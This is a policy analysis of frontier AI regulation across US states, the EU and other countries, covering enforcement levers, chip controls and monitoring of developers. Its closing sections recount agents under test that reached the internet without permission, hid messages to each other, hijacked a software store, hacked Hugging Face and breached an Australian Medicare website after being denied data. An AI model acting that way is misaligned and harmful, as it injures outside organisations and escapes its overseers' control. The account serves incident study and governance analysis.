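The nine frameworks influenced one another, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than nine independent frameworks would be. CSIS points out that the same companies, campaigners and academics took part in several of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Massachusetts and New York both settled on California's criteria for which developers to cover. If all nine share a mistake, the most likely reason is that the same people helped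 shape them.

Jurisdictions also agree much less on scope. The EU code covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the American bills leave out. The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's. CSIS cites estimates that, in May 2026, only three models exceeded California's threshold and about fifteen more exceeded only the EU's. The true figures are probably higher, because several leading developers no longer publish details of how they train their largest models.

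CSIS makes two mistakes about timing. It dates SB 53 from January 2027, which is actually when California must start publishing annual incident summaries. The longest reporting deadline in the EU's code is the same as California's ordinary one, but CSIS writes that the EU gives developers longer to report than most of the American bills do.

### Washington and the states

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace the state laws with a single, light national one. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. That December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override existing and future state AI laws. On 4 June, Representatives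 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft, the Great American AI Act, which combines the measures common to the state laws with a three-year override of state rules on AI development.

None of these steps has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a discussion draft has no legal force and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In October 2026, WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* that the RAISE Act would take effect on 1 January.

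California and New York have both prepared for a federal law. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it. The state's Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York's office may do the same, but requires a copy of each report. Congress could therefore spare companies duplicate reports by setting a federal reporting standard, without overriding state law. California has also barred its cities from enforcing rules passed since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

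The strongest argument for a federal override concerns future state laws. The two existing laws are compatible because New York chose to amend its own, and the next legislature need not do the same. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills. If one required a design change that another prohibited, early reporting would not resolve the conflict. A national regulator could also build expertise that few states can afford.

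SB 53 does not stop a developer from training or releasing a model, so it does not seem to defeat the administration's aim of rapid development. CSIS argues that the state laws serve some of the AI Action Plan's own goals, such as better evaluation of models and protection against malicious use. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing comparable rules, it would defeat the states' policy and end inconsistency between the rules only by removing them.

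Federal agencies have also pursued conflicting policies. In the spring of 2026, CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did for OpenAI and Anthropic. Meanwhile, the administration opposed states that wanted developers to disclose their own tests. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe". The executive order that followed in June made such checks voluntary, yet the same month the government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

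Federal and state duties could conflict in the worked example. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If the agent had been doing secret work for the Pentagon under a contract that forbade disclosure, the developer would not have had to report to California. New York's law lists exceptions for universities and a research consortium but not for federal contracts, so a developer could face incompatible duties there until a court decided which applied.

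### Overlapping institutions between countries

Countries usually have no higher authority to settle such a conflict. Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the book that Chesterman reviews, analyses the result as regime complexity, in which several international institutions have overlapping mandates and affect one another's work. The OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the United Nations have all produced principles, recommendations or agreements on AI. Scholars originally stressed that such institutions were not clearly ranked, but later disagreed about whether the definition of regime complexity requires this. If the OECD and the UN recommended different definitions of a serious incident, neither could overrule the other.

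Maas proposes to judge these arrangements by their effectiveness, resilience and coherence. He deliberately avoids discussing what goals they should serve, because goals may change. That makes his approach flexible, but according to Peters, coherence depends on goals. One institution may succeed in promoting the rapid spread of AI while another succeeds in restricting dangerous models, and people could judge whether the result was coherent only if they shared a ranking of those aims.

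By the UN's 2024 count, about a hundred states had joined none of the main AI initiatives. Most of what these initiatives produce is not binding, so even members take on few duties. A state that has joined none of them may have no conflicting duties, but only because it had no part in making the rules.

The UN's Global Digital Compact includes every region, but only states made commitments in it, and they merely "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights. In the hospital example, the attacker would not have broken any promise to the UN, because its developer had made none.

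The Compact also led to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The first dialogue was due to take place in Geneva in July 2026, according to an opinion column in UN Today. The column describes a comprehensive treaty as unrealistic, partly because states could hardly verify compliance. It suggests that the major powers start with common risk categories, testing standards and ways to report incidents.

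The United States and China have taken a small step in that direction. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November, but the announcement placed no duties on companies.

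An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments would have a gap on the American side, because no federal AI law requires developers to report incidents to the federal government. The laws described above send their reports to California, New York and the European Union. If the escaped agent had attacked a hospital in Shanghai, American diplomats might have had nothing to tell the Chinese government until California or New York forwarded a report or the developer volunteered one.

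### Avoidance or experiment

Critics of fragmented rules fear that companies will move to where they are weakest. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups, argues that coherent governance is simpler to implement and builds trust. Supporters of polycentric governance see differing rules as a chance to experiment.

Moving would not help a developer escape the reporting rules. New York's law applies to any model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and the EU's applies to models on its market. To avoid them, a developer would have to give up its customers there as well as its offices. Relocation would work better against rules on the computing power used for training, such as those in SB 1047, because a company can rent a data centre elsewhere. In the cases CSIS describes, companies had the easier option of opposing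 demanding provisions before they became law.

At least three states now have laws on frontier AI, which suggests that states have not been competing to offer the weakest rules. These laws matter most for developers that had lagged behind the leaders, but they have converged on what the leading companies found acceptable. Making a company's risk management framework compulsory does not make it good, and even the best company's risk management scored only 34 per cent in a SaferAI review cited by CSIS.

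The case for letting states experiment depends on results as well as variety in their laws, and so far there are almost no results. New York adopted California's definitions in March 2026 without evidence that California's law, SB 53, worked. The law had been in force for less than three months, and California had not yet published any figures on incidents. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on the other bills.

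Researchers could still learn from the difference in deadlines once the states publish anonymised summaries of incidents, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. They could check whether reports made within 72 hours contain too little detail to be useful, and whether officials use the 12 days they gain. If Congress passed a three-year override in 2027 that covered incident reporting, it could end the comparison before New York had published its first summary.

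## Steering developers at home and across borders

Compatible rules still have to change what developers do. A state can threaten a developer's sales, withhold the chips it needs, attach conditions to public contracts, make it pay for the harm it causes, or take control of the company. How well each method works depends largely on whether the developer is based in that state or only sells there.

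### Fines and exclusion from the European market

The European Union buys more frontier AI than it produces, so it mostly steers foreign companies by regulating what they sell in Europe. In the summer of 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or, for AI in products such as medical devices, August 2028. It did not postpone its powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Only the Commission can enforce the rules for these models, as the law firm Freshfields explains, so a developer need not deal with 27 national regulators.

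The European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and give access to its model for an evaluation. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the whole Union, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may offer its own safeguards first, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the case. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request.

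The European Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's other rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access to its model. *Article 101* of the act caps the fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The cap is based on the whole group's turnover, so Google's would reflect its parent company's advertising revenue as well as its AI sales. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

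The largest possible fine is 3 per cent of annual revenue, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that keeps 30 per cent of its revenue as profit would need about 37 days to earn the money back.

Losing the European market could cost a developer much more than the largest fine. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of €10 billion a year, earns 20 per cent of it in the EU, and keeps 30 per cent of that European revenue after paying the direct costs of serving those customers. Training costs are excluded because the developer would train its models anyway. Leaving Europe would cost it €10 billion × 0.2 × 0.3 = €600 million a year, while the largest fine would be €300 million, or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. In general, a year's absence costs more than the largest fine when the European share of revenue, multiplied by the share of that revenue the developer keeps, is above 0.03.

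This developer would do better to comply than to leave as long as compliance costs less than €600 million a year. But it could also stay and break the rules. If compliance costs €100 million a year, breaking the rules is cheaper whenever the yearly chance of the maximum fine is below one in three. A credible threat of exclusion makes breaking the rules much less attractive.

A developer has more reason to leave when a European rule affects its business everywhere. If it could satisfy the Commission only by holding back a new model worldwide, and rivals took a quarter of its sales in the meantime, it would lose €750 million a year at the same margin. It would do better to withdraw from Europe, or at least keep the new model out. A developer that can make a separate European version has much less reason to leave.

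The Commission had apparently issued no fines or orders under these powers by early December 2026. Its first formal step was to ask developers for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. But in November, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

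Four months is too short to call this a failure. The EU's record with large online platforms suggests that fines will be slow and fairly rare. Since it began supervising platforms under the Digital Services Act in April 2023, the Commission has made 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The fines were €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. The Commission replies to critics that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants companies to improve their services. It closed one case against Meta after the company made concessions, so the number of fines understates the law's influence.

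Jurisdiction is the harder problem. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. But the AI Act exempts research and testing, and lawyers argue that this puts the escaped agents beyond its reach, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). If they are right, the EU can control what a developer sells in Europe but not what goes wrong in its laboratory beforehand. Capacity is a bigger problem for the parts of the act that member states enforce. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

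### American controls on chips

The United States can restrict access to the chips that AI developers almost everywhere need. Its export laws let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company ships certain goods abroad, including goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The department can therefore control shipments of a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. Because the exporter must get the licence, the department can hold back a foreign developer without authority over it.

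The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the department tightened the limits to cover those too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licensing system to most of the world. Close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, and sales to China remained blocked.

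The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies had to comply. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it issued a new regulation stating that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Because the rule was never enforced, nobody can tell whether worldwide caps would have worked.

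The new regulation addresses a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre, because only data crossed the Chinese border. Under the rule of 16 November, exporters need a licence to send the chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Data centres must find out who ultimately owns their customers. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department considers smuggling from these countries a higher risk.

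The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a reasonable figure for training, 750 of them perform 3 × 10¹⁷. They would need over a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent most frontier training. It will do less to stop a company from running a finished model for its customers, because the company can spread that work over many small, unconnected data centres.

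The rule leaves out "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. A data centre therefore needs to know who its customers are and what they are doing with the chips. The department also cannot take back chips already abroad. A data centre that already serves such companies has 90 days to get a licence, and the penalty for failing is that it may not be able to buy more chips.

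The evidence on the controls' effect is mixed. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. That is a large gap in the controls, but it also suggests that they had some effect, because Chinese companies would have less reason to rent machines in Southeast Asia if they could buy all the chips they wanted at home. Most of this renting was legal at the time, so it reflects how the government wrote the rules more than how it enforced them.

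Smuggling is harder to measure. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. By November 2026 the department still had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and the commerce secretary has faced criticism for that decision. A former OpenAI researcher has claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with chips they could not legally import, but the claim comes from a social media post, which is weak evidence.

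Jurisdiction is the American government's smallest problem in controlling chips. The government lacked the will to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and under the narrower controls it has struggled to track chips after they leave the factory. To help with both, the House has passed a bill that would bring remote access to chips under the export laws, and senators are considering proposals to track chips.

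### Chips in return for regulation

The American controls depend on who the customer is. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making them depend on how the customer's country regulates AI. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's rules for frontier developers. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

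Within each country, a developer would have to notify the government before a large training run, show that its security was adequate and share the results of safety tests. Later it might need approval to train or release a model. A company that refused could not accumulate enough chips for frontier work. To make the import ban enforceable, manufacturers would give each chip a unique number and enter it in a registry. Inspectors would randomly check that chips were at their registered locations. Some chips might eventually contain hardware that transmitted their location.

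Belfield's case rests on the small number of suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Governments that controlled those few companies could offer something that every country with AI ambitions wants. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would work less well if developers learned to train strong models with fewer chips, or with chips spread across many sites.

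The bigger obstacle is political, because the United States would have to lead such a scheme but has no federal law of the kind it would demand from others. An executive order required American developers to report large training runs when Belfield wrote, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. China would have little reason to accept inspections from an agency it regarded as American unless it got chips in return, and the current controls are meant to prevent China from getting them.

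A crude version of the bargain may already be forming. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or blacklist companies. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The announcement came before the new American rule, but Malaysia was already under scrutiny over diverted chips. The condition so far is that countries keep chips away from China, and it does not cover how safely developers train their models.

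### Public contracts and lawsuits

A government can also set conditions as a customer. It needs no new law for this, because public bodies already decide what to buy and on what terms. For instance, it could require any model it buys to have passed an independent safety test, which might also benefit the developer's other customers.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows a government using its purchasing power to influence a developer, though it did so to remove restrictions on a model. It also shows that the money at stake may be small, since the agreement would have paid at most about $100 million a year, or 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion. A company can give that up unless it would also lose other customers. Purchasing works better on companies that depend on the state, as many defence contractors do. It has no effect on developers that do not sell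 to the government, or on models that a company uses only internally. In the United States, the main limit is political will, since the government is a large enough buyer to ask for stricter safeguards. A small country may want stricter safeguards but spend too little to influence a developer.

Liability relies on courts instead of officials. In the United States, people can generally sue a company for negligence or for selling a defective product. The EU revised its product liability rules in 2024 so that they clearly cover software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. Under the EU rules, a victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. With liability, the developer has to judge for itself which precautions would spare it from paying damages.

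Courts have begun to apply these ideas to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a chatbot company for her son's suicide. The judge let her proceed with the claim that the company's app was a defective product, and the parties later agreed to settle. The case shows that a lawsuit can lead to a settlement without a new AI law or interest from the government of the day. But a settlement gives other developers little guidance on what the law requires.

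Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 per cent risk of an accident costing €500 billion. The expected harm is €5 billion. A developer with €50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is €0.5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend €1 billion on precautions, even if they eliminated the risk. Governments could narrow this gap by requiring developers to carry insurance, although the amount insurers can pay is also limited.

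Victims also have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult if the attacker changed it or used several. If the developer is foreign and has no assets in the victim's country, a judgment there may be worth little until a court in the developer's home country agrees to enforce it. Lawsuits depend less on political will than fines do, because victims start them, though a legislature can still take away the right to sue. Suits over ordinary accidents within one country are limited mainly by the courts' capacity to establish what happened, and cross-border suits by jurisdiction.

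### Taking control of a developer

The most drastic option is for the state to own or run the developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places this at the end of a scale, after governments first require reports and tests, then decide who may use certain models, and later direct computing power towards state projects. Governments would probably seize a company only in a crisis.

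American officials already have powers for the earlier steps. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic, to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Seizing a company outright would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress would therefore have to authorize a seizure by law and fund compensation for shareholders.

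The government could instead buy part of a company, as it did with the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in AI developers. A minority stake might give officials a board seat, but it would also give the government a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly. According to the Cairo Review, American laboratories are more likely to come to resemble defence contractors, which are privately owned but depend on the state and accept its security rules.

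A government that took over an AI laboratory would still need researchers to tell it whether a model was dangerous, and those researchers could resign. The Cairo Review argues that this is why China, which could take over a laboratory more easily than the United States, prefers to steer its companies. The Chinese government can do so through party channels, security reviews, compulsory registration of models and the allocation of computing power. A nationalised laboratory that lost its best staff could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

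The main limits on a government takeover of an AI developer in the United States are political will and the ability to run a laboratory well, while every other country is limited by jurisdiction. France could seize an American developer's Paris office and get office equipment and some staff, but the model weights would probably be elsewhere.

### Models that anyone can download

All these methods work only if a person or company can comply. When the Commission requests the withdrawal of a closed model, the developer can switch off access for every European user the same day. But a developer cannot recall weights it has published, or restore safeguards that users have removed from their copies. A fine might deter other developers from publishing weights, but it would not affect the copies already in circulation.

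The authorities can still act against companies that distribute or use the model. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Removing an app from the main stores will deter many casual users, but it will not stop someone who runs the model on their own computer. If the model is good at hacking, one determined user may be able to cause serious harm.

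Open models also limit what a state can achieve by controlling closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best downloadable models match the best closed ones after about four months. A government that keeps a dangerous closed model off the market therefore gains about four months, on average, before people can download a comparable one.

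That time can be valuable if, for instance, hospitals and banks use it to repair their systems first. The voluntary scheme that Trump set up in June 2026 gives officials up to 30 days with a new model before release, about a quarter of the lag. A permanent ban on a closed model is harder to justify, because after a few months it would mostly restrict people who obey the law.

The four-month lag between closed and open models is an average over many abilities, and a particular dangerous ability could spread faster or more slowly. The lag might grow if governments held back more closed models, since developers of open models can learn from the outputs of closed ones. Large open models still need expensive hardware, so chip controls can limit how many copies a criminal group or a rival state runs.

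American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models, and a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there fear a ban. The United States could stop its own companies from using these models, but not people elsewhere, and only the Chinese government has the authority to prevent a Chinese developer from publishing new ones.

### The same developer in three states

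Suppose an American developer sells a model that helps criminals break into hospital networks. The United States, the European Union and a country of five million people all want the developer to add safeguards that would cost €50 million a year.

The United States has power over the whole company because it can restrict exports of the model, and its courts have jurisdiction over the developer's headquarters, bank accounts and executives. The EU's leverage is the €600 million a year that the developer in the earlier example would lose by leaving Europe, so the developer will probably add the safeguards. If the small country accounts for 0.5 per cent of the developer's revenue, leaving would cost only €15 million a year, and the developer would leave rather than pay for the safeguards.

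| Lever | Home state (United States) | Large host (EU) | Small host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Can stop sales at home and restrict exports | Can threaten a loss that matters to the developer | Can block the product, at little cost to the developer |
| Chips | Licenses exports of advanced chips | Depends largely on American-designed chips | Depends on American-designed chips and may need licences |
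| Public contracts | Large military and civilian buyer | Large buyer if member states act together | Small buyer |
| Liability | Courts can reach the developer's main assets | Courts can reach its European assets | Courts may find no assets to reach |
| Takeover | Possible with an act of Congress | Local offices and data centres only | Local offices and data centres only |

A small country does better if it asks for something the developer already provides elsewhere. Once the developer has built safeguards for Europe, extending them to another market may cost almost nothing. This is one reason smaller jurisdictions tend to be what Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* calls "rule-takers rather than rule-makers". But the rules they take were written for other countries' problems, and a safeguard that works in German may fail in Khmer. Several small countries could also make the same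 demand together.

Some small countries have leverage over AI developers, even without a large market, because they are home to companies in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. But if either country used this leverage, it would also hurt a company on which its own economy depends.

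Italy has tried to regulate two foreign developers, with different results. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and returned about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italy's legal powers and market had hardly changed between the two cases. OpenAI wanted the Italian market and had a service it could change, while DeepSeek apparently cared less about its Italian users and had already published the weights of its best-known model for anyone to download.

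Host states may also choose not to use the power they have, so they can appear to have less leverage than they do. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and argues that the more strongly political leaders feel competition over AI, the more they invest in the state's power to compete. Countries with young AI industries negotiate with foreign developers to get capital and technology. A government that hopes to attract a data centre may be reluctant to fine the company that would own it.

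### Whether developers would move

Governments often hesitate to regulate because they fear that companies will go elsewhere. Chesterman cites stem-cell research, in which the United States fell behind after religious campaigners secured a moratorium in 2001. But a frontier AI developer needs much more than the laboratory and grant that stem-cell researchers could find in another country.

The largest data centres cannot move, and replacing one takes years. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Few countries could supply that at short notice. The chips would also need American approval. The November rule exempts companies based in the United States from the new licences for Singapore and the other four countries, provided they report what they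 do. An American developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape regulation would lose this exemption and need a licence for every shipment of advanced chips.

Moving to another country would not exempt a developer from rules that apply based on where its customers are, such as the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

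The objection that developers can move abroad to avoid rules is stronger for future investment. A developer cannot move an existing data centre, but it can build the next one abroad, which over ten years may have much the same effect. It can also open a research office abroad, and researchers can move more easily than companies. Rules on training are the easiest to avoid in this way, but the home state can reduce the risk by applying them to any company based there, wherever it trains its models.

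Foreign customers can also switch suppliers. The Cairo Review warns that each improvised intervention by Washington makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive abroad. A hospital in Brazil that lost access to Anthropic's newest models overnight in June 2026 might reasonably choose a less capable model that it can keep on its own servers. The American government would then have a little less influence over how that hospital uses AI, even though no developer had moved.

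## Monitoring developers and their systems

A government that wants to fine a developer or restrict its chips first has to know what the developer did. Outsiders can't easily learn this because developers train and test new models on their own machines for months before anyone else can use them.

Monitoring has five requirements. A monitor needs access to the model or the records, and the technical skill to interpret them. It then has to detect the important event among many unimportant ones, and disclose it to the people affected or to an authority. Somebody also needs the power to act on the finding, for example by ending a test or withdrawing a model.

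Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A developer can turn away excellent evaluators. An agency with a legal right to every log may employ nobody who can read them, and experts with full access can examine records from the wrong week. A company can find a break-in and tell no one, or an inspector can report a danger to a ministry that has no authority over the company. In two incidents in 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' computers, and different steps failed in each incident.

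### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets online, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. According to the chronology OpenAI published in August, its staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times before the attack.

In May some agents began leaving notes for one another in a software store that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed one agent using the store as a message board and others going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The next day responders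 found that agents had taken control of the store, so they shut it down and cancelled the agents' passwords. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a new alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and it found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. When OpenAI asked about them on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

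Hugging Face had therefore detected the attack but didn't know who was behind it, and OpenAI, which had evidence about the attacker, didn't know that an attack had taken place. No public authority made either discovery. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* similarly reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it.

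OpenAI had access to its own systems and had staff who could interpret them. On 27 June, they correctly worked out what the agents were doing. The main failure came after detection, when people who saw the evidence did not stop the test and those in charge did not learn how significant it was. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless.

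About six weeks after the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over records, but an official has to know that something happened before sending one.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

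| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website and retrieves public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of old test and training runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI, as nobody has read the email yet |
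| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, rates the impact as low and takes the website offline | Agency executives and Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| 19 September | A minister's staff inform other ministers' offices | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
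| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

The government received OpenAI's email 84 days after the breach, counting from the US date. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised and that Sam Altman had declined to appear.

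The Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. The agency treated the email as a routine technical problem. On 19 September a ministerial aide suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

A more watchful Australian agency might have found on its own in June that somebody had broken in. The website's logs were good enough for staff to check OpenAI's account against them once they knew where to look. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

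But Australia could not have learned from the logs that the intruder was an unreleased model without the usual safeguards, what OpenAI had asked it to do, or which other organisations it had visited. Only OpenAI had that information. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Testing every AI product on sale in Australia would not have helped either, because this model was not on sale.

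Australia had technical expertise and contact with OpenAI, but these were not enough for it to learn promptly that one of the company's agents had entered a government website. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July. The agent had entered the website five weeks earlier, but the directorate did not hear of it until seven weeks after the notice. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister met Altman about a week before OpenAI formally notified the government.

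OpenAI has since become faster at warning governments about hacks. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors training in real time, which allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Searching the older records takes much more work. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator, in about three weeks. No government evaluator with a budget that size could repeat the search, even if OpenAI gave it all the data.

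Notification remained voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised compulsory reporting and a regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review had recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has published the recommendations but not the findings behind them.

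OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing law, but nobody has tested this in court. The federal police had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime.

### What a developer lets outsiders see

Outside researchers got a closer look at the Hugging Face attack than any government is known to have had. OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days. The researchers read messages between agents and about 1,300 full records of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

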